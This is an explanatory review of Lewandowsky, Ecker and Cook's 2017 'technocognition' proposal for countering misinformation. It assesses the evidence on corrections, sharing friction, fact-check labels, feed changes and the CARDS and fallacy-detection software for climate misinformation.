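# Technocognition: Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook's proposal for countering misinformation in the post-truth era

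## Why the 2017 paper called misinformation a structural problem

Technocognition is an approach to countering misinformation that uses findings from psychology to design the systems through which information spreads. The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky, Ullrich Ecker and John Cook named it in their 2017 paper, *Beyond Misinformation*. Roughly the last quarter of the paper sets out the proposal. The rest diagnoses the problem, and its main claim is that misinformation has political and social causes that corrections alone cannot remove.

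Misinformation here means false or misleading information, whatever the intention of the person spreading it. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook use "post-truth" to describe public discourse in which many people no longer apply ordinary standards of evidence. Their search of the world's media found 40 uses of the word in 2015 and 2,535 in 2016.

### What a correction can do

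Debunking, which means correcting a false claim after people have encountered it, usually works only in part. People can accept a correction and still rely on the false claim, which psychologists call the continued-influence effect. *Would I lie to you?*, a 2023 study of party loyalty and Brexit, describes the usual test. Participants rate their belief in several claims, read that some were wrong, and rate them all again. Belief in the false claims falls, but it generally stays higher than if participants had never encountered them. The remaining influence often looks larger when researchers ask indirect questions to check whether participants still use the false claim in their reasoning.

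In 2016 a fake news site reported that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump, and the fact-checking site Snopes reported that he had not. Lewandowsky used the case in slides published by EU DisinfoLab (2022), a Brussels organisation that studies disinformation, to illustrate how people may call a corrected story false and still act as if they rely on it. Warning people beforehand that they may read something untrue reduces this effect but does not remove it.

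Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded from this research that an effective correction must meet two conditions. It must not directly challenge the recipient's worldview, and it must explain either why somebody spread the false claim or what happened instead. They illustrate the second condition with experiments in which mock jurors keep using inflammatory pretrial publicity even after being told to disregard it. The jurors stop when they have reason to suspect the motives behind the publicity, for example because an over-eager prosecutor may have leaked it to the press.

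The condition about worldviews has weaker support. It rests in part on the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to weaken. In the best-known case, reported by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in 2010, conservatives who read that Iraq had possessed no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. Lewandowsky and colleagues cited similar findings on climate change and vaccination. Other researchers then had trouble reproducing the effect. Wood and Porter tested it for *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016) and told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that months of work on thousands of subjects had produced no consistent evidence of it. People across the political spectrum moved at least part of the way towards the facts, most willingly when the facts contradicted the other side. Wood and Porter had posted their paper more than a year before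 *Beyond Misinformation* came out, but its reference list omits them. Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook almost certainly knew of the problem. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, Cook joked about Ecker's efforts to undermine most of the backfire effects in the *Debunking Handbook*, a guide by Cook and Lewandowsky.

So a correction that offends someone's politics may work less well, but it seldom makes matters worse. "Must not" is too strong.

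### Belief changed and votes did not

The experiment that matters most to the paper's argument found that corrections worked. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, including Lewandowsky and Ecker, ran it online in November 2015, when Trump was one of 14 Republicans seeking the presidency, and reported it in *Processing political misinformation* (2017). The 1,776 Americans in the final sample rated eight of Trump's campaign statements from 0 to 10. Four were true (such as that the US spent $2 trillion on the war in Iraq) and four were false (such as that vaccines cause autism). Only some participants saw Trump's name on the statements. Everyone then read a short explanation of why each statement was true or false, with a non-partisan source, and rated the statements again, either immediately or a week later.

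Attributing a statement to Trump made his Republican supporters believe it more and Democrats believe it less, whether it was true or false. After the explanations, both groups believed the false claims less, and the team found no backfire effect. To measure accuracy, Swire and colleagues subtracted each person's belief in the false statements from their belief in the true ones. This report calls the difference discernment. Discernment improved after the explanations but slipped over the following week, as people partly returned to their earlier beliefs.

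The corrections did not reduce support for Trump. Among his supporters, how much a person's belief in his false claims fell was not significantly associated with any change in their feelings towards him or their intention to vote for him. A second experiment with 960 people, in July 2016, had similar results, and it made little difference whether Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan website supplied the correction.

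Participants read as many true Trump statements as false ones, so affirming the true ones may have raised his standing while correcting the false ones lowered it. Swire and colleagues say this could explain the null result, and they wanted the experiment repeated with other politicians. *Beyond Misinformation* reports the finding without that caveat. A cautious reading is that people can accept a correction without changing their political loyalties, at least over a week and when they see both true and false statements.

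Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook considered it too simplistic to think that more effective corrections would end pervasive misinformation. They still expected debunking to be useful, along with inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading technique and showing how it works so that they resist it later. One such technique is the use of fake experts. A story shared more than half a million times in 2016 claimed that tens of thousands of scientists had declared global warming a hoax. It was based on a petition with 31,000 signatories, which anyone with a bachelor's degree in science could sign, and fewer than 1% of the signatories had any expertise in climate science. Someone who has learned how the tobacco industry used the same technique is more likely to spot it. But the claim about the scientists dated from 1998, and to explain why it had such a large audience 18 years later, Lewandowsky,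 Ecker and Cook examined the society in which it spread.

### Five trends

Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook name five developments and describe them mainly with American data. The first is a decline in social capital, meaning goodwill and trust between people, trust in institutions and civic engagement. In 1985, Americans had an average of three people they could confide in. By 2004 the average was two, and a quarter of Americans said they had no one. Income inequality also grew, and the top 1% of earners received 85% of all income growth between 2009 and 2013.

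Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook also point to political polarization, which they consider lopsided. A study of votes in Congress from 1879 to 2013 found that Democrats had shifted little in 40 years, while Republicans had moved right to a degree not seen since the 1880s. Trust in science similarly fell among conservatives over about four decades but stayed high among liberals.

The paper's last reason is the break-up of the media into many outlets with separate audiences. R. Kelly Garrett and two co-authors found that a Republican who knew the relevant evidence would wrongly answer questions about Barack Obama's birthplace or Iraqi weapons only 3% of the time. The figure was above 30% for a Republican with the same knowledge who used conservative websites heavily. Democrats showed a similar but smaller effect on a question about Mitt Romney.

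Some of the evidence linking these trends to post-truth politics is correlational. US senators from more unequal states are more polarized, and heavy users of partisan sites hold more false beliefs, although people who already lean towards those beliefs may also seek out the sites. The evidence is stronger on climate change, where conservative think tanks and political operatives ran a documented campaign to cast doubt on the science. One analysis of 39 million words from 164 contrarian organisations linked corporate funding to polarizing content, but this is also a correlation.

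The rest is conjecture, since Lewandowsky and colleagues offer no study that connects, for example, the loss of confidants with belief in false claims. They chose the trends for their "likely link" to radical political movements, which they thought were likely to rely more on ideology than on evidence, and both steps are uncertain. In the body of the paper they write that the trends "may have contributed", but in the abstract they write that the post-truth world "emerged as a result of" them. The evidence supports the wording in the body.

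In *The "Echo Chamber" Distraction*, one of nine commentaries on the paper, Garrett, whose 3% and 30% figures the paper had quoted, argued that the problem was disinformation campaigns, not the fragmentation of audiences. In their reply, *Letting the Gorilla Emerge From the Mist*, Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook conceded that they had only partially addressed the political intent behind much disinformation. They also identified another obstacle, that policy making in the United States is largely independent of what the public wants.

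### The American right

The paper finds that the American right is more susceptible than the left to some kinds of misinformation, citing three studies as direct evidence. In the first, people rated how profound they found sentences that a computer had assembled from buzzwords, such as "consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us". Those who endorsed free-market economics more strongly tended to give higher ratings, though the association was modest. The second study linked higher ratings of such sentences to general conservatism and to support for Republican presidential candidates, but found no such link for mundane sentences. In the third, participants judged 16 statements about hazards and benefits, 14 of which were false. Conservatives were more inclined to believe the statements about hazards, such as the claim that kale contains a toxic metal, but not those about benefits.

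Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledged that three studies are limited evidence, and nonsense sentences are quite different from political news. They also left open whether corrections fail more often on one side. Swire and colleagues, whose team included two of the same researchers, saw bias on both sides in their own results. Republicans gave too much credit to Trump's false statements, Democrats gave too little to his true ones, and both groups judged the statements by the speaker. Both findings can be true, because people everywhere may be biased towards their own side while one side, in one country and period, meets more false claims that suit it. Either way, Lewandowsky and colleagues thought it unethical to try to change anyone's worldview. They wanted to weaken the link between holding a worldview and accepting the falsehoods that come with it.

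### From mistaken beliefs to strategy

An epistemology is a view of what counts as knowledge and as good evidence for it. Lewandowsky and colleagues argued that millions of Americans now shared an alternative epistemology that does not meet conventional standards of evidence, and that fact-checks can therefore do little to change their minds. They cited polls in which 51% of Republican primary voters in 2011 thought that Obama had been born abroad, and 20% of Americans agreed that climate change was a hoax by corrupt scientists. These polls show that many people held false beliefs, or were willing to tell a pollster so, but not that they had abandoned the ordinary rules of evidence. The fact that Trump supporters revised their beliefs when they read a sourced explanation suggests that many had not.

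Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook's argument about the content of the claims was better supported. They noted that climate denial offers no coherent alternative account of the climate and that its arguments contradict one another. This incoherence makes sense if the purpose is to create doubt and delay action. They proposed that most post-truth claims work the same way, reducing trust in facts without offering another explanation. Experiments gave this some support, since an accurate statement about climate change and a misleading one tended to cancel out when people read them together.

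Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook describe post-truth politics as a "rational strategy" that politicians use in pursuit of political objectives. False claims and provocations can exhaust or distract people. In November 2016, Trump attacked the cast of the musical *Hamilton* on Twitter just as news broke that he had agreed to pay $25 million to settle fraud lawsuits over Trump University. Google users searched far more for the quarrel than for the settlement, though this doesn't establish that Trump planned the distraction. Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook call this part of their analysis "sketchy" because it drew mainly on media commentators. If falsehood is a strategy, politicians may abandon it once it stops working, so it is worth changing the conditions that make it effective.

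Lewandowsky later sharpened the distinction in *Willful Construction of Ignorance*. In his reading, the officials who claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction were contesting a single reality, where the weapons either existed or did not. In many of his false claims, by contrast, Trump rejects the idea that truth is independent of opinion.

The diagnosis also entered policy work through *Technology and Democracy*, a 2020 report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with Lewandowsky as lead author. The report traced the pressure on democracy to the competition for users' attention, the design of the choices platforms offer, the algorithms that select content, and misinformation itself. *Misinformation as strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026), a review Lewandowsky co-wrote, takes as its main subject what the 2017 paper only sketched. It accepts that disinformation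 has long been used to persuade, but argues that its use to create uncertainty about what is true has become more prominent. Influencers, algorithms and ordinary users now build "alternative realities" together, and generative AI speeds up the production of misleading content while also supplying tools to detect it.

### Symptom or cause

If misinformation has deep social causes, those causes may do all the harm attributed to it. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, argued against the view that misinformation is too rare to matter and has no causal influence on politics or behaviour. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agreed that it should not be ignored and that it shapes the form false beliefs take, since somebody has to come up with the idea that vaccines cause autism. But they denied that such an idea causes people to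 refuse vaccines. They argued that mistrust and polarization come first and produce both the appetite for the false claim and the refusal, so without the claim a mistrustful parent would still refuse, giving some other reason or none.

Tay, van der Linden and colleagues, including Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook, replied in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (2026) that the influence runs both ways. A parent who distrusts doctors looks for warnings about vaccines, finds false ones, and then trusts doctors even less. Anyone who counts only a false claim's direct effect on behaviour misses the effect it has by increasing distrust.

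The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. *Beyond Misinformation* also traced the appeal of false claims to polarization and declining trust, so the remaining dispute is over how much misinformation adds once those are in place. EU DisinfoLab's slides cite an experiment in which exposure to misinformation about vaccines, rather than factual information, cut people's intention to get vaccinated by more than 6%. That is a causal effect, but on intentions rather than behaviour. The Trump experiment arguably favours Altay and Mercier, since correcting people's false beliefs did not change their votes. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), still listed the extent of misinformation's effect on real-world behaviour among the significant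 open questions. The reciprocal account is the more plausible of the two, but nobody has yet reliably measured how much misinformation contributes.

### Can anyone say what counts as misinformation?

Other critics object to the concept of misinformation. Some say that researchers cannot reliably distinguish it from claims that are merely contested, and that they end up applying the label to opinions they dislike. Others say there is too little misinformation to justify the alarm. *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?* (Adams and colleagues, 2023), for example, asks whether the countermeasures are proportionate to the actual scale of the problem or only to its perceived scale. Some American conservatives regard the whole field as a pretext for censoring them.

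Lewandowsky, Ecker, Cook and several co-authors answered all three charges in *Liars know they are lying* (2024). On identification, they argue that deliberate deception often leaves evidence. Investigators can compare a company's public statements with its internal documents, as they did with the tobacco industry, or what a politician's lawyers say on television with what they are willing to say in court. This answer works well for disinformation that leaves such evidence, but less well for honest mistakes or true facts presented misleadingly, which the field also defines as misinformation.

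How rare misinformation appears depends on what one counts. By one estimate in Lewandowsky's slides, untrustworthy news outlets made up 14.0% of engagement on Facebook and 2.3% on the web overall. Counting by outlet leaves out false claims that appear in reputable ones, such as a senator's false claim in a newspaper interview. These figures are also averages, which can hide a few people who read little besides untrustworthy outlets. The critics are right that most people's news does not come from fabricated sites, but a remedy aimed only at those sites would miss much of the problem the 2017 paper described.

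Whether the charge of censorship holds depends on the remedy that researchers propose. *Liars know they are lying* defends methods that leave people free to speak. The 2017 paper had already ruled out "directives or censorship". It proposed using transparent and democratic processes to change information architecture, meaning the platform rules and design that determine what people see and how easily they can share or comment.

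## What technocognition proposes and how its platform designs have performed

Lewandowsky and colleagues defined technocognition as having two parts. In the first, people from several disciplines design information architectures that "nudge" users away from spreading misinformation. A nudge, in the sense popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. The second part is a programme to educate the public and improve journalism, also based on research into how people think. The three psychologists reasoned that if technology could help split the public into groups with separate realities, it might also help reconnect them. This is more a hope than an argument, because something that can divide people may not be able to reunite them.

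### The recommendations

The paper makes eight recommendations for education and institutions, extending a list that Peter Pomerantsev and Michael Weiss drew up in 2014 to counter Kremlin propaganda. Half concern the media. An international organisation would rate disinformation, much as the group Climate Feedback already rated climate articles. Media organisations and bloggers would sign a charter on accuracy, newspapers would appoint an editor to debunk false stories in circulation, and think-tank guests would have to disclose who they work for and any conflicts of interest.

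Most of the other proposals are about education. Students would learn which online sources to trust, and the public would learn how disinformation campaigns, trolls and targeted advertising work. Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook also want more people to speak up, because those who hold a rare opinion often think it is common. In two Australian surveys, 5% to 7% of respondents denied that climate change was happening, but they believed that between 43% and 49% of the population agreed with them. People who think their opinion is widely shared are harder to persuade, but even a few dissenting voices can change that impression.

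The five technological recommendations are closer to what the word "technocognition" suggests. They begin with automatic fact-checking software, which platforms could use to warn people who are about to share something false. A web app that Google was sponsoring would help journalists check claims against police and government records.

The fourth recommendation concerns readers' comments. In one experiment, people read a neutral blog post about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about, and name-calling in the comments was enough to polarize their views of the technology. Websites could employ moderators or make readers pass a short quiz on the article before commenting.

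The last proposal is to change what platforms recommend. Facebook shows people posts similar to those they have liked, and Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested adding material that is further from users' preferences. If it is too far from them, users will find it offensive and ignore it. Lewandowsky and colleagues left the right distance as a question for research.

### Limits and objections

Lewandowsky and colleagues ruled out censorship and attempts to change people's worldviews, and required the techniques to aim at political neutrality. A communicator may still look for a messenger who shares the audience's outlook. They assumed, "for the sake of the argument", that politicians already wanted a better information landscape, and described their proposals as tools that people could use if the political will existed.

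In *Misinformation and Worldviews in the Post-Truth Information Age*, Ira Hyman and Madeline Jalbert (2017) objected to the proposal's limited treatment of worldviews and called its recommendations for future research narrow. Four of the five research questions that Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook listed concern how well a tool works: whether inoculation against one misleading technique protects against others, whether lessons in judging information have lasting effects, how unfamiliar recommended material should be, and whether badges from fact-checkers make a website more credible. The fifth is whether a flood of "alternative facts" weakens people's belief that anything can be known. None concerns how people form their worldviews, although Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook had attributed much of the problem to worldviews and the social trends behind them.

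The charge is largely fair. Hyman and Jalbert noted that the paper's case for leaving worldviews alone rested partly on the disputed backfire effect. The ethical reason for leaving them alone is stronger. A platform that tried to change its users' politics would be doing what conservative critics already accuse the field of doing.

Others doubted the diagnosis or the remedies. According to *Not So Fast Responses to Technocognition Classification and Clarification* (2017), a summary on the left-wing American blog Daily Kos, the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap distinguished four types of fake news that may each need a different solution. Colleen Seifert argued that misinformation had not necessarily changed much, since propaganda has always existed. Elizabeth Marsh and Brenda Yang thought teaching people to check sources was no longer enough, because fake news sites had become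 so hard to tell from real ones. They wanted people to learn to judge the argument itself.

In their reply, *Letting the Gorilla Emerge From the Mist*, the three psychologists welcomed all nine commentaries as constructive and combined their suggestions into a single proposal. They thought it might work if American policy makers were accountable to the public. The reply made the proposal more political but no easier to test.

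### Three uses of the word

The meaning of "technocognition" narrowed within three years. In *Citizens Versus the Internet*, Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020) listed it beside nudges and boosts as one of three kinds of psychological intervention, and defined it as a "cognitively inspired technological intervention" in information architecture. Most of their examples add friction, a small effort such as answering a question or pausing before a user can share or comment. Public education, half of the original programme, now fell mostly under boosts, which teach people lasting skills, such as asking how many people in a thousand a drug protects from a stroke when an advertisement gives only a percentage.

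Kozyreva and colleagues took their examples of friction from working platforms. WhatsApp limited forwarding to five chats at a time after rumours led to mob lynchings in India. Telegram let group administrators impose a wait between messages, and Twitter tested prompting people to open an article before retweeting it. Kozyreva and colleagues thought such small changes could have significant effects on platforms of this size, but gave no figures. They also warned that authoritarian governments use friction to keep citizens away from information.

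The categories overlap. Kozyreva and colleagues acknowledged that reminding people about accuracy before they share is both technocognition and a nudge. They preferred boosts, partly because users keep the skills that boosts teach, whereas a platform can reverse a design change and opponents of the change can learn to get around it.

In a later book chapter, *Understanding and Countering Misinformation About Climate Change*, John Cook described technocognition as the interdisciplinary combination of technology and psychology, and added critical thinking, communication and computer science to the fields it draws on. A computer game that teaches people to recognise misleading techniques would fit this description. Kozyreva and colleagues would call the same game a boost, because they class inoculation as one.

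Two such games are Bad News, in which the player builds an audience by publishing fake news, and Cook's own Cranky Uncle, in which a cartoon uncle teaches the player the techniques of science denial. Cook (2021), in *Cranky Uncle*, calls this "active inoculation" because players learn the techniques by using them instead of only reading a warning. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, analysed ratings from about 15,000 Bad News players, who rated misleading posts as less reliable after the game than before it. The study had no control group. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed several experiments with such games in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* and found that players had mainly become more suspicious of all news, including true news,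 rather than better at telling true news from false.

### The Norwegian comment quiz

The 2017 paper recommended a quiz that NRKbeta, the technology site of the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK, had introduced in February 2017. On some articles, readers had to answer three multiple-choice questions before they could comment. For example, readers of an article explaining a proposed surveillance law had to identify what the abbreviation DGF stood for. Readers who answered correctly could write whatever they liked.

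NRKbeta's regular readers seldom caused trouble. Its editor, Marius Arnesen, told CNN, in a report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, that the problem was people who arrived from NRK's home page, read only the headline and rushed to comment. The quiz was supposed to show that commenters had read the article, and to slow them down. Arnesen hoped that even 15 seconds might "take the edge off the rant mode" (Nieman Lab, *This site is "taking the edge off rant mode"*, 2017). Readers with some technical skill could get round the quiz, and one posted a script showing how. Ståle Grut, the journalist who came up with the quiz, answered that it wasn't meant for them.

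The quiz closes the comment box to anyone who answers wrongly. Grut described it as a way to "nudge" people, but a nudge, as usually defined, leaves every option open and easy to take. Kozyreva and colleagues class the quiz as technocognition for this reason. They also stress that it doesn't censor anyone's opinion, because the questions test whether readers know what the article says, not whether they agree with it. This also means that someone can pass the quiz and then post a falsehood.

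The results of NRKbeta's quiz are hard to interpret. Nieman Lab's *Remember that Norwegian site that made readers take a quiz before commenting* (2017) reported on the first 14 articles with the quiz, after five months. On average, 72% of attempts failed, and many more people took the quiz than commented. The most-commented article had 77 comments, and more than 300 people had taken its quiz. By January 2018, NRKbeta had used the quiz on 30 articles and recorded about 5,500 successful attempts, 11,000 failures and 1,200 comments, according to CJR's *A news site gave would-be commenters a quiz. Here’s what happened* (2018).

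About 1,600 of those failures came from one article, where Grut had forgotten to mark the correct answer, so nobody could comment. Without them, the failure rate is still about 63%. Media coverage had also brought in foreign visitors, who tried to answer questions in Norwegian. Grut concluded that many readers treated the quiz as a game and did not want to comment.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that the quiz improved the discussion. In November 2017, readers of an essay about the iPhone argued furiously over whether its author should have capitalized the "i". After a few hours the editors switched the quiz on, and readers stopped and went back to arguing about Apple. But Grut had also found that the quiz favoured "the most eager with the most time on their hands", and that the quality and tone of comments sometimes declined. *Early Results from NRKbeta’s Comment Quiz Plugin Show Readers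 Enjoy the Quiz*, published by the WordPress news site WP Tavern, concluded that a short quiz does little to stop the most motivated ranters.

NRKbeta chose articles for the quiz because it expected trouble on them, not at random, so nobody can say whether the quiz improved the comments. Arnesen saw this difficulty from the start and asked whether fewer comments would count as success.

In their 2017 paper, Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook liked the quiz because a website could automate it, but a journalist had to write the questions. The Coral Project, which makes commenting software for newsrooms, pointed out that writing them would be a heavy burden for *The Washington Post*, which published about 1,200 stories a day. It also thought readers might feel the site was keeping them at a distance.

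### Friction before sharing

Researchers have tested friction on sharing much more carefully. The psychologist Lisa Fazio asked some participants to explain how they knew a headline was true or false before saying whether they would share it. In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help reduce the sharing of false news* (2020), an online experiment with 501 people, this made them less willing to share false headlines and had no effect on true ones. The benefit disappeared for headlines they had seen before, which is a limitation because popular falsehoods are the ones people see repeatedly.

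A lighter version asks people to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline, so that they have accuracy in mind when deciding what to share. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group.

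These are intentions, and people may behave differently on a real platform. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues tested the prompt on Twitter in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021). They sent private messages to 5,379 users who had shared links to the right-wing sites Breitbart or Infowars, asking each to rate one headline. Over the next day, the average fact-checker rating of the news sources these users shared rose by about 5%, so the prompt seems to have a small but real effect on behaviour.

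In *Exoskeleton for the Mind*, Kim, Ueno and colleagues (2023) tested friction by building a cartoon agent called Elemi that appeared inside Twitter. In the version they labelled "technocognition", Elemi sat beside the share button. A user who clicked on it was asked whether the tweet was accurate and why, and then saw a graph that supposedly showed other users' answers. Another group used a version that blurred false tweets, and a control group used ordinary Twitter. Fifty-seven people took part in the first session and 49 returned about two weeks later. Each time they read 20 true tweets and 10 false ones.

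The friction made no significant difference to accuracy. In the second session, people using the technocognition version correctly judged 85% of false tweets and 77% of true ones, compared with 83% and 75% in the control group.

This result is weak evidence. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect. In the first session, only one of 19 people clicked on the agent, so the others received little or no treatment. The researchers also asked everyone, including the control group, to say aloud whether each tweet contained misinformation, which is much the same prompt the agent was meant to provide. The study measured judgements of accuracy, whereas the better evidence for friction concerns sharing.

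The complaints may be more useful than the scores. Of the 14 people who used the technocognition version in the second session, 11 said it was not easy to use, and they disliked having to go through each step. Companies that depend on users' attention have little reason to require steps that users dislike.

### Warnings on disputed posts

Warnings reduce belief and sharing more than accuracy prompts do. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Labels cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among participants who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Most participants were answering surveys and saw labels on a high proportion of the false posts.

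Platforms label only a small part of what is false, and readers may take a missing label as a sign that a post is true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect*. Participants who saw no labels were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. Those who saw warnings on some of the false headlines were willing to share 16.1% of the ones with a warning and 36.2% of the ones without. A labelling scheme that misses most falsehoods could therefore do some harm.

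A different drawback of hiding a post behind a warning is that people may open it out of curiosity. In a pilot for their study, Kim and colleagues gave 17 people a version of Elemi that covered false tweets. The 15 who understood what it was for still opened 43% of the covered tweets on average, and some said the cover had made them curious.

Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016, and Lewandowsky and colleagues cited its early warnings as a promising development. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would end the programme in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Meta had also shown posts to fewer people once fact-checkers rated them false,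 but it attached no such penalty to the notes. Meta made its decision even though the experiments on warnings had not turned out badly, which illustrates the 2017 paper's condition that its tools would be used only where there was political will.

### Changing the feed

The paper's proposal to broaden people's feeds had its largest test on Facebook around the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment, which was run with Meta and had 23,377 participants. For three months, the researchers reduced the content users saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes chosen in advance, including hostility towards the other party and belief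 in false claims. They also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts that remained.

This is strong evidence that a moderate change of sources has little effect, at least over three months during an election campaign. It doesn't rule out effects over years, or from changing everyone's feed at once.

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 presidential campaign. The participants installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their feed to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write, classify and converse. The LLM picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures. The extension moved these posts down the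 feed for some participants and showed more of them to others.

After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. Two points is not much, but the team estimated that Americans' feelings towards the other party had taken about three years to change that much. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts after the extension is removed. The experiment was about hostility, so it can't show whether people also came to believe fewer false claims.

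The two experiments differed in platform, year and length, so they can only be compared loosely. Still, the Facebook team changed whose posts people saw and found no effect, while the team on X changed how hostile the posts were and found a small effect within days. Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook asked in 2017 how far recommended material should sit from a user's own views, but the tone of that material may matter more. Piccardi and colleagues also did not need X's permission, because their extension worked in the user's own browser. This partly avoids the problem of political will, though only for people who choose to install the extension.

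## Software that detects and corrects false claims

The 2017 paper's first technological recommendation is automatic fact-checking, which some researchers call the "holy grail" of the field. Cook has since helped build software that attempts part of this task for claims about climate change. One program identifies the claim in a text, another identifies the fallacy in its reasoning, and an LLM then writes a correction.

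### Identifying the claim and the fallacy

CARDS (Computer Assisted Recognition of Denial and Skepticism), a program that Travis Coan, Cook and two colleagues introduced in 2021, identifies contrarian claims about climate change. It sorts paragraphs under five main claims, each with its own sub-claims: global warming is not happening, human greenhouse gases are not causing it, its impacts are not bad, solutions will not work, and the climate movement or its science is unreliable. To train the program, experts hand-labelled thousands of paragraphs from contrarian blogs and conservative think tanks.

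To explain what is wrong with a text, software has to identify the misleading technique as well as the claim. Cook's group classifies these techniques using FLICC, which stands for fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry picking and conspiracy theories. In *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation*, Zanartu, Cook and colleagues (2024) trained a detector to recognise 12 fallacies from this classification. They labelled 2,509 texts with both the claim and the fallacy, and found that people argue for the same claim in many different ways, so software can't infer the fallacy from the claim alone.

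One of their texts contains the claim that people, animals and plants would all be healthier with more carbon dioxide in the air. This is claim 3.3 in CARDS, a version of "climate impacts are not bad". The researchers found the fallacy, oversimplification, by splitting the argument into premises and a conclusion. The stated premise, that carbon dioxide helps plants grow, is true. The conclusion is that emitting more of it will be good for plants. This follows only if extra carbon dioxide has no harmful effects on plants, which is an unstated premise. That premise is false, because the resulting warming brings heat stress and flooding that damage crops.

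The researchers did this analysis by hand, and only for difficult texts. The detector instead learns from the labelled examples which wording tends to go with which fallacy. It has no label for sound reasoning, so it assigns a fallacy to any text it receives.

### How accurate the detector is

Zanartu and colleagues tested the detector on 256 texts it had not been trained on. For each fallacy, they measured precision, the share of the detector's labels that were correct, and recall, the share of texts containing the fallacy that it found. The detector found 14 of the 20 test texts that oversimplified, a recall of 0.70. It also applied the oversimplification label to four texts that belonged under other labels, so 14 of its 18 uses were correct, a precision of 0.78.

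The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for oversimplification is 2 × 0.78 × 0.70 / (0.78 + 0.70), or 0.74. The highest possible score is 1, and a detector scores well only if both precision and recall are high. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which the team also tested, labeled 158 of the 256 texts as oversimplification. These included all 20 texts that were correctly labeled that way, but its precision was 0.13 and its F1 only 0.22.

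The detector's overall F1 was 0.73, an average that gives each of the 12 fallacies equal weight. Its lowest score was 0.43, for false equivalence, which had only 52 training examples. Slothful induction (drawing a conclusion while ignoring the relevant evidence) had 178, but the detector scored only 0.53 on it. This fallacy is easy to confuse with cherry picking, which also ignores most of the evidence but cites a selected piece of it. The two are the most common fallacies in climate myths, according to *New Publication*, an article on Skeptical Science, the website Cook founded, so the detector is weak on a fallacy it will often need to classify. Its perfect score for fake experts was based on only seven test texts.

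Zanartu and colleagues described their scores as 2.5 to 3.5 times better than those of two earlier detectors, which had reached 0.21 and 0.29 on climate texts. The comparison is loose because each team used its own texts and set of fallacies. Zanartu and colleagues also found faults in the earlier data, including identical texts with different labels and texts that appeared in both the training and test sets. Their detector is probably better, but nobody can tell from these figures by how much.

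GPT-4 scored 0.30 on the same 256 texts. Its prompt listed the fallacies' names without definitions or examples, whereas the detector was trained on about 1,800 labelled texts. The version tested dates from January 2024, so the score is now mainly of historical interest.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests mostly concern claims rather than fallacies. Allaham, Lokmanoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLMs for Governance with Human Oversight*, gave 16 LLMs the instructions that human labellers had used for CARDS. On the five main claims, the original CARDS program outperformed GPT-4o. The team then trained the older GPT-3.5 on the CARDS examples for $106.65. The retrained model outperformed both, and on articles circulating on social media it was about as reliable as two experts with more than 20 years' experience in climate communication.

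Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, used an LLM to study speeches in the US Congress from 1994 to 2023. According to Ehrhart, Burel and Troncy (2026), in *ClimateSense at ClimateCheck 2026*, that work suggests that LLMs given only written instructions have overtaken models trained on examples at classifying climate contrarian claims.

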